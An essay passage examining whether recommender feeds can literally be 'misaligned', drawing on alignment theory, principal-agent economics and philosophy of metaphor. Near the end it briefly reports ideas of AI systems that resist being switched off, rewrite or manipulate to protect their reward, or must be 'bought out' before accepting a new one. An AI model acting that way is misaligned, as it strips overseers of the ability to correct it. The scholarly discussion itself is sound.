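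The history counts against the claim that "alignment" has always meant good motives, but it gives less support to people who call feeds misaligned. MIRI's broad definition made good outcomes the test of success, but it was a definition for advanced machine intelligences. Dai and Christiano disagreed about what such a machine must do to count as aligned, and their disagreement did not address whether the word could apply to something with no goals.

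## The view that alignment is a relation and needs no agent

People who call feeds literally misaligned can reply that the word never required a motive. Jha and colleagues point out that in ordinary speech, one thing is aligned with another when the two agree or fit together. On this view, anyone who calls an AI system misaligned has to say what should fit with what.

Jha and colleagues describe three ideals of alignment that fill these places differently. Under task reliability, an AI is aligned if it does what its developers want, and misaligned to the extent that it falls short of this. Under social judiciousness, it is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society. Takeover avoidance concerns very advanced systems, which are misaligned if they optimize for undesirable effects in the world. A feed that maximizes clicks, as its designers wish, and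 makes some users addicted could be aligned under the first ideal and misaligned under the second.

| Ideal | What should fit | What it should fit with | Verdict on the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | The developers' intentions | Aligned |
| Social judiciousness | The system in the setting where people use it | A moral or social standard from outside | Misaligned |
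| Takeover avoidance | What a very advanced AI optimizes for | Targets that don't involve taking control | Not applicable |

Jha and colleagues discuss recommenders under the social ideal, where the thing that should fit can be software together with the people and institutions around it. *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) had also argued for assessing whole systems. For a feed, the whole system would include the staff who choose the metrics and the people who write posts to attract replies. Such a system may have no single motive, which is a problem for Christiano's definition but not for the social ideal.

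Jha and colleagues reserve a separate term, "preference alignment", for systems that have preference-like states and whose preferences are desirable by some standard. This suggests they don't think plain "alignment" requires such states.

However, they also deny that one ideal could unite all three, because a step towards one can be a step away from another. That is compatible with "aligned" having a single meaning, just as moving a bakery closer to one village may take it further from another without changing what "close" means. A bigger problem for the single-meaning view is that the first term of the relation also changes, from measurable behaviour to social effects to the hidden target of a superintelligence. If "misaligned" means only that something doesn't fit with something else, it is literally true of many feeds, but it tells the listener very little until the speaker says what doesn't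 fit with what.

### Recommendations and people's goals

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, fill in the terms of this relation for recommenders. They begin with the general problem of getting an AI system to act in line with the values of its principal, the party it acts for. Their "recommender alignment problem" is that of aligning recommendations with the goals of users, of the people who design the system and of society at large. The thing to be aligned is now a list of recommended items, which isn't trying to do anything. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, uses the word "aligned" even more freely, first for metrics that are imperfectly aligned with users' interests and then for the recommendations themselves.

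Clickbait is one of the earliest examples of misalignment that Stray and colleagues give. Early recommenders often showed people the items they were most likely to click on, which rewarded catchy titles whether or not the articles were any good. Companies responded with other measures, such as how long people stayed on a page before coming back. Later, Facebook and others trained classifiers on examples people had labelled as clickbait. Stray and colleagues find the same steps in many such repairs. Staff notice a bad result, name it, find a way to detect it, and adjust the system so that it happens less, without needing to ask what the recommender wants.

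Stray and colleagues warn, however, that replacing clicks with time spent in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. They also worry that the staff notice mainly the problems that affect people like themselves.

"The goals of users" is still vague. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI could align with: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. The paper is about artificial agents, but the list also applies to feeds. Someone who opens a feed and scrolls has given it hardly any instructions. If they click on nearly everything it shows them, the feed fits their revealed preferences well, but it may still be against their interests.

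Gabriel gives several reasons not to rely on revealed preferences. People sometimes choose things that harm them, for example because of addiction or because they care too little about the future. Some preferences are malicious. People who have had few opportunities may have learned to want less than they deserve. A further, technical problem is that many different sets of preferences would explain the same behaviour. For example, a person who watches ten videos about a celebrity's divorce might enjoy them or be unable to stop.

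In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon choose a standard close to Gabriel's informed preferences. They want recommenders to optimize more for what users would want to do if they had more information and more time to deliberate. They call a feed unaligned if it departs from this standard, even if users click on it often.

### LaCroix's structural definition

The philosopher Travis LaCroix gives a more systematic account in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026). He adapts it from principal-agent theory, the part of economics that studies what can go wrong when one party acts for another. He defines a value alignment problem as one that arises from a human principal delegating a task to an AI agent. It can arise if the agent's objective function doesn't match the principal's true objective, or if one of them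 lacks information that the other has.

LaCroix sorts these problems along three axes. The objectives axis is about how well the system's formula captures what the principal really wants. The information axis is about how far people can observe, understand and check the system. The principals axis is about how many people have a stake in the system and how much their aims differ.

His main example is software used to decide where police patrol. Its purpose, charitably described, is to reduce crime. Nobody can observe future crime, so developers train the software to predict it from past arrests. But arrests depend on where the police have been as well as where crimes happen. Police make more arrests in a heavily policed neighbourhood, so the software sends more officers there, and they make still more arrests. The residents, who have the most to lose from this, have the least power to correct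 it. The problem therefore involves all three axes, even though the software may predict arrests very well.

A problem on one axis can remain after people fix the others. Publishing X's ranking weights reduced the gap between what its staff and outsiders knew, but didn't change what the formula rewards. Even if X then chose weights that perfectly captured the company's aims, the formula could still serve users with other aims badly.

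LaCroix's definition does not require agency, although he calls the system an agent throughout. He says that an artificial agent has no inherent values, and that its "values" are just the objective functions people have programmed. He was more explicit in an earlier draft, *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), where he noted that philosophers usually take agency to require intentional action and added that "even a more inclusive notion of agency is unnecessary for generating value-alignment problems."

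On the objectives axis, he seems to be right about his own definition. The definition needs a person with an aim, a task that the person hands over, and a formula that captures the aim badly. "Agent" here is a role that software can fill without wanting anything, just as a vending machine can replace a shop assistant.

The information axis is less clear. LaCroix borrows the term "moral hazard" for cases where the agent has information that the principal lacks, or where the principal can't observe the agent's inner workings. In economics, the agent is typically someone like a mechanic, who knows which repairs a car needs and can exploit the customer's ignorance. In *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a review of LaCroix's 2025 book, Nyrup (2026) objects that an AI system doesn't necessarily have any information about its own behaviour, let alone the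 ability to use it as a person would. X's engineers may not know what their ranking model has learned, but the model isn't hiding it from them. The information axis can therefore do without agency only if it concerns what people don't know about the software.

LaCroix has changed his view of how the axes relate. In the 2022 draft he thought the real cause of value alignment problems was unequal information, and that badly matched objectives only made them worse. By 2026 he held that a badly specified objective can cause such a problem on its own when the agent is an AI. The later view fits feeds better, because X's formula would go on rewarding the wrong posts until somebody changed it, even if everyone could read it and foresee its effects.

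LaCroix's definition does require somebody to delegate something. With a feed, the company gives the software the job of choosing posts, and users arguably do the same when they open the app. Earthquakes go against what people want, but the definition excludes them because nobody has given them a task. Nobody gave the economy a task either, at least not in any straightforward way, so Kulveit and colleagues, who call economies misaligned, would need a looser relation than LaCroix's.

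### The engineer's objection

Vendrov and Nixon wrote that any account of the problem has to explain why recommenders aren't already aligned. An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender replied that they didn't know what this meant. The engineer said people certainly prefer Netflix's or YouTube's recommendations to a random selection, so "in that basic sense, I think we are already aligned." The engineer added that without a way to measure alignment, nobody could tell whether they were making progress.

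Someone answered that they weren't so sure about the random selection. They had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations, which made them spend more time on the site than they wanted. They suggested a minimal test of whether the user is better off with the recommender than without it.

Even if the engineer is right about what people prefer, recommendations can beat a random selection and still be far from what users want. The engineer's comparison shows only that the two are related, which is consistent with Vendrov and Nixon's claim that the usual metrics were weakly correlated with what users care about.

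The demand for a measure is harder to meet, but one of Vendrov and Nixon's own proposals suggests an answer. They propose sending users a monthly summary of how they spent their time and letting them say how they would like to spend it. Suppose a woman spends ten hours a week on a video site and would like one hour of politics, three of entertainment and six of educational videos. She actually watches four hours of politics, four of entertainment and two of educational videos. To match her wishes, four of her ten hours would have to shift to educational videos. If only three had to shift the next month, the recommendations would fit her stated wishes better.

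Companies have also measured narrower kinds of fit. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks a random sample of viewers how well the video they have just watched matches their interests. According to the answers, when Meta's earlier rules of thumb classed a video as a match, they were right 48.3 percent of the time, compared with 63.2 percent for a model trained on the answers. Meta then used the model's predictions as one input to the ranking and tested the change on more than 10 million users. High ratings in the survey rose by 5.4 percent and low ratings fell by 6.84 percent.

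So people can measure whether a feed fits a particular standard. But the woman's ideal week may be wishful thinking, and a viewer can say that a video matches their interests while regretting the evening they spent on the app. A later commenter in the exchange about Netflix observed that people say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. If a service followed what people said and more of them cancelled their subscriptions, it would be unclear what they had really wanted. Rohin Shah raised a similar worry that users who were asked to reflect might remove everything that seemed like unvirtuous fun, then stop using the product because it was dull. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* describes measuring recommenders' effects on long-term well-being as an open challenge.

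LaCroix concedes even more to the engineer, arguing that nobody can measure, even in principle, how misaligned a system is if its objective is sufficiently complex. If developers could reliably measure the gap between the formula and the true objective, they could use that measure to write a better formula, and the gap would close. This argument seems too strong. Long interviews with a thousand users might show that a feed serves them badly, but no company could conduct an interview for every post it ranks. A measure can therefore reveal a problem even if it is too expensive or not detailed enough to replace the formula.

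In any case, something can be true before anyone has measured it, as when two walls are out of line. The engineer's objection is a reason to doubt confident claims about how misaligned feeds are, or about whether they are getting better. Shah thought the evidence that recommenders cause serious harm was weak, and Vendrov and Nixon came to agree and added a note to their post. That is a reason to doubt that some feeds are misaligned, but not a reason to think that calling them misaligned makes no sense.

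### Nyrup on stretching the word

Nyrup's main complaint is that LaCroix applies "the value alignment problem" to too much. LaCroix counts anyone affected by a system's creation or use, even indirectly, as having a stake in it. Nyrup imagines a child who never used any of the technology but is killed in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips. Her death is a grave injustice, but Nyrup doubts that it helps to describe it as a problem about delegating tasks, since part of the injustice is that she had no say in those tasks. He thinks LaCroix's use of the term goes too far beyond its ordinary meaning.

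This is a good objection to part of LaCroix's account. A principal is supposed to be someone who delegates a task, and the child delegated nothing. If she counts as a principal anyway, almost any harm that involves AI becomes a case of misalignment.

But Nyrup would also use the word for systems without motives. He fully accepts the objectives axis and suggests using "value alignment problem" for that axis alone. He likes it partly because it replaces loose talk about values and goals with a specific problem, in which people delegate a task and the system optimizes a bad proxy. A feed that ranks by engagement when the company wants satisfied users has this problem, so Nyrup would let people call it misaligned.

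His restriction would matter for people who don't use the system. Stray and colleagues mention driving directions that send traffic through quiet neighbourhoods. The drivers and the company may both get what they want. The residents gave the software no task, so on Nyrup's narrower usage their complaint is presumably not about alignment, unless the company also meant to spare them. Stray and colleagues count society's goals as part of the alignment problem, so they can say the directions are misaligned with the residents' interests. Ordinary usage doesn't clearly favour either side. People do say a bus timetable is badly aligned with school hours, even if the bus company never promised to serve the school.

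### Aligned with whom?

The advertising company's feed fits its owner's aims but not its users'. Someone might object that if the feed is both aligned and misaligned, we say nothing definite about it by calling it misaligned.

LaCroix accepts the premise, and writes that a model can be well aligned relative to one principal and misaligned relative to another. He adds that it is incoherent to call a sufficiently complex system aligned with everyone in every respect. He thinks this matters less for a system like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because its target is narrow and few people have a direct stake in it. A large feed, by contrast, has millions of users with different aims, and it also affects people who don't use it.

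The word can still be literal. "The station is to the left" is also incomplete, because it depends on which way the speaker is facing, but it can be plainly true when both people know which way that is. Altman similarly made it clear enough that he was comparing feeds with their users' long-term preferences. The danger is that two people will compare a feed with different things without noticing. An executive who says that the feed is aligned may be thinking of the company's strategy, while a critic who says that it isn't may be thinking of teenagers' sleep, and both could be right.

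*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) tries to keep all the parties in view at once. It describes alignment as a relation between four parties: the AI agent, the user, the developer and society. A system is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at the expense of another, for example by manipulating users to serve the developer's goals. It can also favour the user at society's expense, or society at the user's. (It could even favour the AI agent, but that makes little sense for a ranker with no interests of its own.)

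This makes an overall verdict possible, because a feed can earn its owner money without favouring the owner disproportionately. But someone then has to decide what balance is fair. If a feed shows one advertisement for every ten posts, users lose some time and the company can pay its staff. Few people would call that misaligned, though more would if the feed showed one for every two posts. Measuring how well the feed fits each party's wishes wouldn't settle which balance is fair.

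*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) considers only the developer and the individual user. It focuses on fiduciary duties, such as those a lawyer has to a client. People owe these duties to particular beneficiaries, so the paper does not need to weigh everyone's interests at once. The complaint is that a developer's system advances the developer's interests at a particular user's expense.

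If alignment is a relation, nobody can establish it by examining the software alone. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human intentions and values don't provide one fixed target, and that alignment isn't a verifiable property of a model. Suppose a man's feed shows him many videos about whisky, which he enjoys, and then he decides to stop drinking. Until he enters this preference or starts scrolling past the videos, the feed's software and its predictions about him stay the same, but its recommendations no longer fit what he wants. On the relational view, the feed has become misaligned with him. Someone who thinks alignment depends on a system's motives would say the feed's alignment hasn't changed.

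## Misaligned incentives in economics

People who think that a feed can be misaligned without wanting anything have a precedent in economics. Economists and management writers often call incentives misaligned. They mean that a bonus plan, for example, encourages people to do something other than what its designer hoped for, not that the plan has motives.

The concern about misaligned incentives predates the term. Jensen and Meckling (1976) begin *Theory of the Firm* with a passage from Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that company directors manage other people's money and so won't watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. In *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, Ma and Shleifer (2025) credit Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means with first documenting, in 1932, how far ownership and control had separated in large corporations. Berle and Means looked mainly to the law to stop managers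 from enriching themselves at the owners' expense, while Jensen and Meckling put more weight on private arrangements such as financial incentives.

"Alignment" was a technical term in economics by February 2001, when Robert Gibbons used it in a survey of incentive theory. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, wrote of the "misalignment of performance measures with the principal's objective". Gibbons's survey is a year older than Shapiro and Shachter's little-noticed paper on value alignment, and thirteen years older than the drafts in which MIRI switched to "aligned AI". Other economists may well have used the word before Gibbons. The economic usage came first, but these dates don't show that AI researchers borrowed the word from economics.

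### Principals and agents

Jensen and Meckling define an agency relationship as a contract under which one person, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service that involves making some decisions on the principal's behalf. If both try to do the best they can for themselves, the agent will not always act in the principal's interest. Suppose a manager owns a tenth of a company and spends $10,000 of its money on a grander office. The manager bears only $1,000 of the cost and the other owners bear the rest, so the office may seem worth having to a manager who would never have paid the full $10,000 for it.

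Owners can pay for audits and other monitoring. The manager can also spend money on guarantees of good behaviour, which Jensen and Meckling call bonding. Some divergence usually remains, and they call its money value the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and the residual loss. These costs arise in almost any joint effort, and Jensen and Meckling give the writing of their own paper as an example.

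Jensen and Meckling say that a manager's failure to maximize the firm's value can be perfectly consistent with efficiency. If preventing a $9,000 loss would take $20,000 in audits, for example, the owners are better off accepting the loss. Showing that two parties' interests diverge therefore doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. Similarly, a feed whose ranking departs somewhat from what users want might still be the best that anyone can build at a reasonable cost.

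The conflict in this theory is between people. Jensen and Meckling assume that individuals pursue their own interests, and they warn against treating the firm as a person with intentions.

### Rewarding A while hoping for B

A manager who takes a grand office is taking something the owners never meant to give. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) describes a different problem, in which people do exactly what the rules reward, but whoever made the rules had hoped for something else. The 1995 paper updates a version Steven Kerr published in 1975.

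One of Kerr's cases compares American soldiers in two wars. In the Second World War, they went home when the war was won, so even a soldier who cared only about getting home had a reason to obey orders. In Vietnam, they went home at the end of a fixed tour of duty, regardless of how the war was going. Kerr adds that mutineers in Vietnam were far more likely to be given rest than punished. He thought this helped explain why disobedience was so much more common there. The case illustrates how a change in the rules could put soldiers at odds with their commanders even if the soldiers wanted the same thing in both wars, though it is weak as a historical explanation because the wars differed in many other ways.

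Kerr's other main case is the health claims division of an insurance company. The company measured the accuracy of its payments by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when it paid them too little but often kept quiet when it paid too much, and new staff soon learned the motto "When in doubt, pay it out!" The annual raises made things worse, because outstanding workers got 5 percent, nearly everyone else got 4, and grossly negligent workers still got 3. Anyone absent or late three times in six months lost the whole raise, so the company got good attendance rather than the good work it hoped for.

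Kerr blamed such results partly on managers' fascination with simple, countable standards, and partly on some parts of a job being easier to see than others. He also listed hypocrisy, where the people who set the rewards get the behaviour they want and only say they wanted something else. An observer who thinks the advertising company foolishly rewards time spent while hoping for satisfied users may have missed this possibility.

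Kerr himself called these arrangements "fouled up" reward systems. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a later chapter on management control, says he encouraged organizations to "align" their reward systems with the behaviour they desire. It criticizes accounting researchers for later reducing the reward system to incentive pay and neglecting the other ways companies influence what people do.

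### Jobs with several tasks

For a long time, economists' standard model could not represent Kerr's problem. In that model, a worker's effort and some luck produce an output, and the owner pays a salary plus a share of it. A larger share makes the worker try harder but exposes the worker to more risk, so the best contract balances incentives against insurance. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, points out that "output" here stands for everything the owner cares about except wages. If the owner can measure and reward all of that, there is no difference between A, which is rewarded, and B, which is hoped for. Gibbons confesses to "continuing embarrassment" that the model could not express Kerr's title.

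Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered jobs with several parts, only some of which can be measured. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents thought a fixed wage would be better because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

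Holmstrom and Milgrom used the example of a homeowner hiring a contractor to show that the opponents could be right. The contractor can spend time on finishing promptly, which the homeowner can measure, or on things like attention to detail and helpful advice, which the homeowner can't. An hour of either is equally tiring. The contractor doesn't mind working up to, say, 40 hours without a bonus.

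On a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to divide those 40 hours however the homeowner likes. If the homeowner adds a bonus for prompt completion, only the hours spent on speed earn extra money, so the contractor spends all 40 on speed. If a job done with no attention to detail is worthless, the homeowner has paid more and got nothing. The best contract of this kind therefore includes no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

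This result depends on strong assumptions, especially that the tasks compete for the same time and that the unmeasured one is essential. If teaching basic skills also made it easier to teach reasoning, the case for rewarding test scores would be stronger. Some bonuses do work. Gibbons mentions a firm that installs car windshields, where output rose after it replaced salaries with payment per windshield, partly because the new scheme attracted faster workers. But that job is unusually narrow and easy to check.

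Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggested remedies other than changing the bonus. An employer can restrict activities that distract a worker from the job. It can also assign easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another.

### Incentive compatibility

Some rules lead self-interested people to do what the designer wants. In Kerr's example, a parent tells a girl about to cut her birthday cake that her brother will take the first piece. If both children want as much cake as possible, she does best by cutting it evenly.

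Economists call a set of rules incentive compatible if each participant best satisfies their own preferences by acting as the designer intends, which often means reporting those preferences truthfully. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for such rules. In one kind of auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to a bidder. Bidding less wouldn't lower the price she pays if she wins, but it could lose her a painting she would have got for $90. Bidding more could leave her paying $110 for it, so she can't do better than to bid $100.

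Whether rules are incentive compatible depends on what the participants want. If the girl wanted her brother to have more cake than she did, the parent's rule, though unchanged, would no longer give her a reason to cut evenly.

Models of pay include the same idea as a constraint. An employer can choose any bonus but has to accept whatever effort the worker finds most worthwhile under it.

### How far a metric can point in the wrong direction

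The economist George Baker used a simple model to work out the loss caused by a badly chosen metric. Gibbons presents a version with two tasks. Suppose a mechanic puts effort a₁ into repairing cars and effort a₂ into advising customers honestly about what their cars need, so that his effort is a = (a₁, a₂). The American retailer Sears once paid its mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorized, and some of them misled customers into authorizing unnecessary repairs.

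The mechanic's work is worth f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ to the owner. The owner would like to pay for that value, but no court could verify it, so the contract has to use a metric, g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. The mechanic receives a salary s plus a bonus b for each point on the metric:

pay = s + b(g·a)

The mechanic's disutility from effort is ½|a|² = ½(a₁² + a₂²), so each additional unit is more tiring than the last. Gibbons also includes luck, but it makes no difference here because the mechanic doesn't mind risk.

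The mechanic chooses the effort that maximizes b(g·a) − ½|a|². One more small unit of a₁ earns bg₁ and costs a₁, so the mechanic stops when a₁ = bg₁. The same reasoning gives a₂ = bg₂. Together,

a = bg

The effort therefore points in the direction of the metric, and the bonus only determines how far it goes.

The owner and mechanic together gain the value of the work minus the cost of the effort. Pay drops out because one gives what the other receives. Substituting a = bg, their surplus is

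f·a − ½|a|² = b(f·g) − ½b²|g|²

This is largest when

b* = (f·g) / |g|² = (|f| / |g|) cos θ

where θ is the angle between f and g. At that bonus, the surplus is (f·g)² / 2|g|², or ½|f|² cos² θ. If the owner could pay for value directly, the mechanic would choose a = f and the surplus would be ½|f|². The best bonus therefore secures a share of the attainable surplus equal to cos² θ, which Budde proposes as a measure of how well a metric fits the principal's objective.

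Suppose a unit of effort is worth 3 if it goes into repairs and 4 if it goes into honest advice, so f = (3, 4). The metric counts only repairs, so g = (1, 0). Then f·g = 3 and |g|² = 1, and the best bonus is 3. The mechanic chooses a = (3, 0), which produces a value of 9 at a cost of 4.5, for a surplus of 4.5. With a = (3, 4), the value would have been 25 and the cost 12.5, for a surplus of 12.5. The bonus therefore achieves 36 percent of the possible surplus, which is the square of 3/5, the cosine of the angle between f and g.

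| What the metric counts | g | Best bonus | Effort | Surplus | Share of attainable surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value itself | (3, 4) | 1 | (3, 4) | 12.5 | 100% |
| Repairs | (1, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) | 4.5 | 36% |
| Repairs, at ten points each | (10, 0) | 0.3 | (3, 0) | 4.5 | 36% |
| Repairs and advice equally | (1, 1) | 3.5 | (3.5, 3.5) | 12.25 | 98% |

Gibbons calls the two parts of the bonus formula scaling and alignment. Scaling is easy to fix. If the metric awards ten points for each repair instead of one, the owner divides the bonus per point by ten and nothing else changes. But no bonus can make up for a poorly aligned metric. If the owner doubles the bonus for repairs from 3 to 6, the mechanic does twice as many, and the value and the cost of the effort both rise to 18, leaving no surplus. Any larger bonus leaves the two of them worse off together than if the mechanic had done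 nothing.

When the bonus is set at the best level, though, counting only repairs still does some good. In this model, alignment is a matter of degree, and a poorly aligned metric can be better than none. Adding even a crude measure of advice raises the share from 36 to 98 percent, although that measure still undervalues advice.

Gibbons also draws from Baker the lesson that a metric should be judged by the actions it encourages, not by how highly it correlates with value. A division's earnings and its company's share price may rise and fall together because both follow the business cycle, but paying managers for earnings could still lead them to neglect the long run. Similarly, people who spend more time on a feed might also be more satisfied with it, perhaps because they have more friends there. That wouldn't show that changing the ranking to increase their time would make them more satisfied.

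The cosine rule does not hold for every worker. Budde considers a principal who values only the first of two tasks and a metric that counts both equally. By the original rule, this metric secures half the attainable surplus. But if doing more of one task makes the other easier, the best course is to do some of both anyway, and the metric secures three quarters. Only the worker's costs differ between the two cases. Budde concludes that the important comparison is between the resulting effort and the best available effort, and that comparing the metric with the objective is useful only as a guide to this.

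### Incomplete contracts and reward functions

In reinforcement learning, developers specify a reward function, a formula that scores how good each action is in each situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares reward functions with contracts. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, and so would perfectly align the agent's incentives with the principal's objective. Real contracts have gaps, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons.

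People who write contracts and developers who write reward functions can't think of everything, so the developers' systems may have side effects that nobody considered. Covering every case would also take too much time and money. Some things can't go into a contract because no court could verify them, just as some can't go into a reward function because nobody knows how to make a machine learn them. Sometimes people leave gaps on purpose, since the parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate when they know more, and developers may plan to revise the reward.

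X's ranking formula may not be a reward function in the technical sense, but it has similar gaps because it uses likes and replies in place of satisfaction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research on jobs with several tasks to warn developers that concentrating on what they can measure may make a system worse at what they can't measure.

The comparison also shows why gaps may do more damage in software than in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that human contracts rely heavily on outside sources, such as law, custom and shared culture, which can supply missing terms. A contractor who agrees to replace a kitchen knows not to block the neighbour's drive with rubble, even if the contract doesn't mention it. X's ranker has no such background to fill gaps in its formula, so anything left out affects a post's score only if it happens to affect one of the predictions.

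### From bonus plans to feeds

Baker's model is good evidence that "misaligned" doesn't always refer to motives. In the model, two lists of numbers, f and g, can be more or less closely aligned. A bonus plan can literally be misaligned with an owner's aims, and people who say so don't think bonus plans have desires.

Someone who applies "misaligned" only to things that try to achieve something can reply that the mechanic does have desires. A bonus plan can do harm only through people who respond to it. Budde's example supports this reply, since the same metric can serve the same objective well or badly depending on who is working. On this view, economists call the plan misaligned because of what it leads someone with interests to do, whereas a feed's formula is carried out by software, which has no interests.

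This reply is right about how bonus plans work, but it doesn't show that the response has to come from something with interests. The calculation depends on the mechanic only through the result a = bg. If a program adjusted the two amounts in the same way, the surplus would still be 4.5, although the program wouldn't want the bonus or find the work tiring. Similarly, X's software puts high-scoring posts near the top without wanting anyone to reply to them. The part of the economic usage that compares a measure with a standard therefore applies to feeds too.

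Other parts carry over less well. A mechanic who sells someone an unnecessary repair may know that it is unnecessary. A mechanic who wanted what the owner wanted would choose a = f without a bonus. The problem with the mechanic comes from a conflict of interest and the limits of what a court can enforce. The ranker, like any AI system on LaCroix's account, has no competing interest, and the problem is that nobody has managed to write down f.

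The remedies also differ. When a metric is poor, economists often recommend a weaker bonus, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's homeowner does best with none. That works because people have motives besides the bonus, and Kerr notes that some employees will care about doing their job well even without a reward. Reducing all the weights in X's formula by the same proportion would not change the ranking, since only their ratios matter. A company can reduce the influence of engagement on a feed only by giving something else more influence, such as survey answers, the time of posting or an editor's choices.

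Restrictions carry over better. For example, X's plan to ignore predicted replies to posts that fish for them resembles an employer's rule against a distracting activity. Changing the terms is easier with software, because engineers can change a ranker's weight directly, whereas a worker may have to be persuaded or paid to accept a new contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that very capable AI systems might also have to be "bought out" before they accepted a new reward function.

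Feeds also affect people to whom the economic phrase applies in its ordinary sense. For people who post on X to attract replies, the ranking formula works much like a bonus plan, as does a metric used to decide which engineers get promoted. A critic can say that these people's incentives are misaligned with users' interests without taking a view on whether the ranker has aims.

Altman goes further by calling the feed itself an example of misaligned AI. Economists who call a bonus plan misaligned don't put the plan in the same category as dishonest employees. Their usage supports saying that a feed's formula is misaligned with what users want more than it supports listing the feed alongside a system that conceals its goals.

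Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would nevertheless accept a single list of misaligned systems. They call an AI misaligned whenever it chooses actions using a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned, and they count biased hiring software and machines that resist being switched off as examples of the same general problem. They separate "weakly strategic" systems, which score well on their stated reward while leaving people worse off, from "strongly strategic" ones, which might rewrite that reward or manipulate people to protect it. A feed would be weakly strategic, if it is either. But they describe even weakly strategic systems as playing a game in which the AI and the human each try to score well on their own reward function, and it is doubtful that X's ranker is trying to do anything.

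## The view that the usage is figurative or trades on ambiguity

Someone who says "the feed is misaligned" may just be using a vivid phrase, with no theory of what alignment is. But there are several ways to depart from a word's plain meaning, and whether her sentence is true depends on which one she is using.

### Metaphor, metonymy and polysemy

A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphor* gives the example of Romeo, who says that Juliet is the sun and leaves his listeners to work out the likeness. Someone who calls a feed misaligned might similarly be describing a ranking program as if it were an agent with aims. Davidson (1978), in *What Metaphors Mean*, argues that words in a metaphor have only their ordinary, literal meanings. If he is right, and if only things with aims can be misaligned, then "the feed is misaligned" is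 false, though it may still help a listener notice something important.

Metaphors can also die. Davidson supposes that people once spoke metaphorically of the mouth of a bottle, which made them notice a likeness between bottles and animals. Now bottles literally have mouths, and there is no likeness left to notice. Grey holds in *Metaphor and Meaning* that most words we think of as literal are dead metaphors. If "misaligned" is one of them, a feed can literally be misaligned. But a metaphor can stay alive despite frequent use. Davidson compares a live metaphor to the surprise in Haydn's Symphony No. 94, which people can enjoy again and again. So the fact that critics have been calling platforms misaligned since at least 2017 is weak evidence that the metaphor is dead.

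In metonymy, a speaker names one thing to mean another connected with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) discusses a similar shift in "I am parked on G St.", where the speaker means that her car is parked there. "The feed" might likewise stand for the company that runs it. "Misaligned" could then keep the meaning Christiano gave it, because a company's staff do try to do things. This reading suits the advertising company, whose managers want more of people's time than those people want to give. But X's vice president of product said the company wants a feed that people like and trust, and a critic who believed him and still called X's feed misaligned would have to mean something else.

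A word is polysemous if it has two or more related senses. Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, contrasts this with "bank", which has unrelated meanings in "river bank" and "financial bank". Metonymy tends to produce regular patterns of polysemy, as when English speakers use one word for an animal and its meat, which they often do ("lamb", for example). Metaphor produces less regular patterns, as when "expire" is used of both a man and his bank card. A dead metaphor can therefore leave a word with two literal senses, and "misaligned" might now have one for bad motives and another for mismatches.

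But a word can apply to different sorts of things without having different senses. "Aunt" means the same thing whether it refers to a mother's sister or a father's sister. People who think alignment is a relation would say that "misaligned" also has a single sense.

### Can someone say it in plain words?

One test for a live metaphor is whether the speaker could make the same point literally without losing anything. The philosopher Stanley Cavell explained Romeo's line "Juliet is the sun" as meaning that Juliet is the warmth of Romeo's world, that his day begins with her, and so on. He thought the "and so on" was significant because a good metaphor keeps suggesting more.

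Someone who uses "misaligned" as Stray and his colleagues do could paraphrase "The feed is misaligned with its users" as "The feed ranks posts by predicted engagement, and the better it does this, the less satisfied its users are on reflection." She probably wouldn't need to add "and so on", which is some evidence that she wasn't using a live metaphor.

It is weak evidence, though. Hills (2008) argues in *Problems of Paraphrase* that people can paraphrase many metaphors without violating the spirit in which the speaker offered them. For example, someone who says "the market is nervous" could say instead that prices are swinging because traders expect bad news, and little would be lost.

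Other remarks about feeds lose more when paraphrased. If Altman had written only that feeds don't serve people's long-term preferences, he would have left out the claim that they are an example of misaligned AI, which is the part people disagree about. Bengio's comparison of companies with AI is open-ended in Cavell's sense, since a reader who learns that companies lobby to change the law may then ask what an AI would do instead.

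### Does it sound like a pun?

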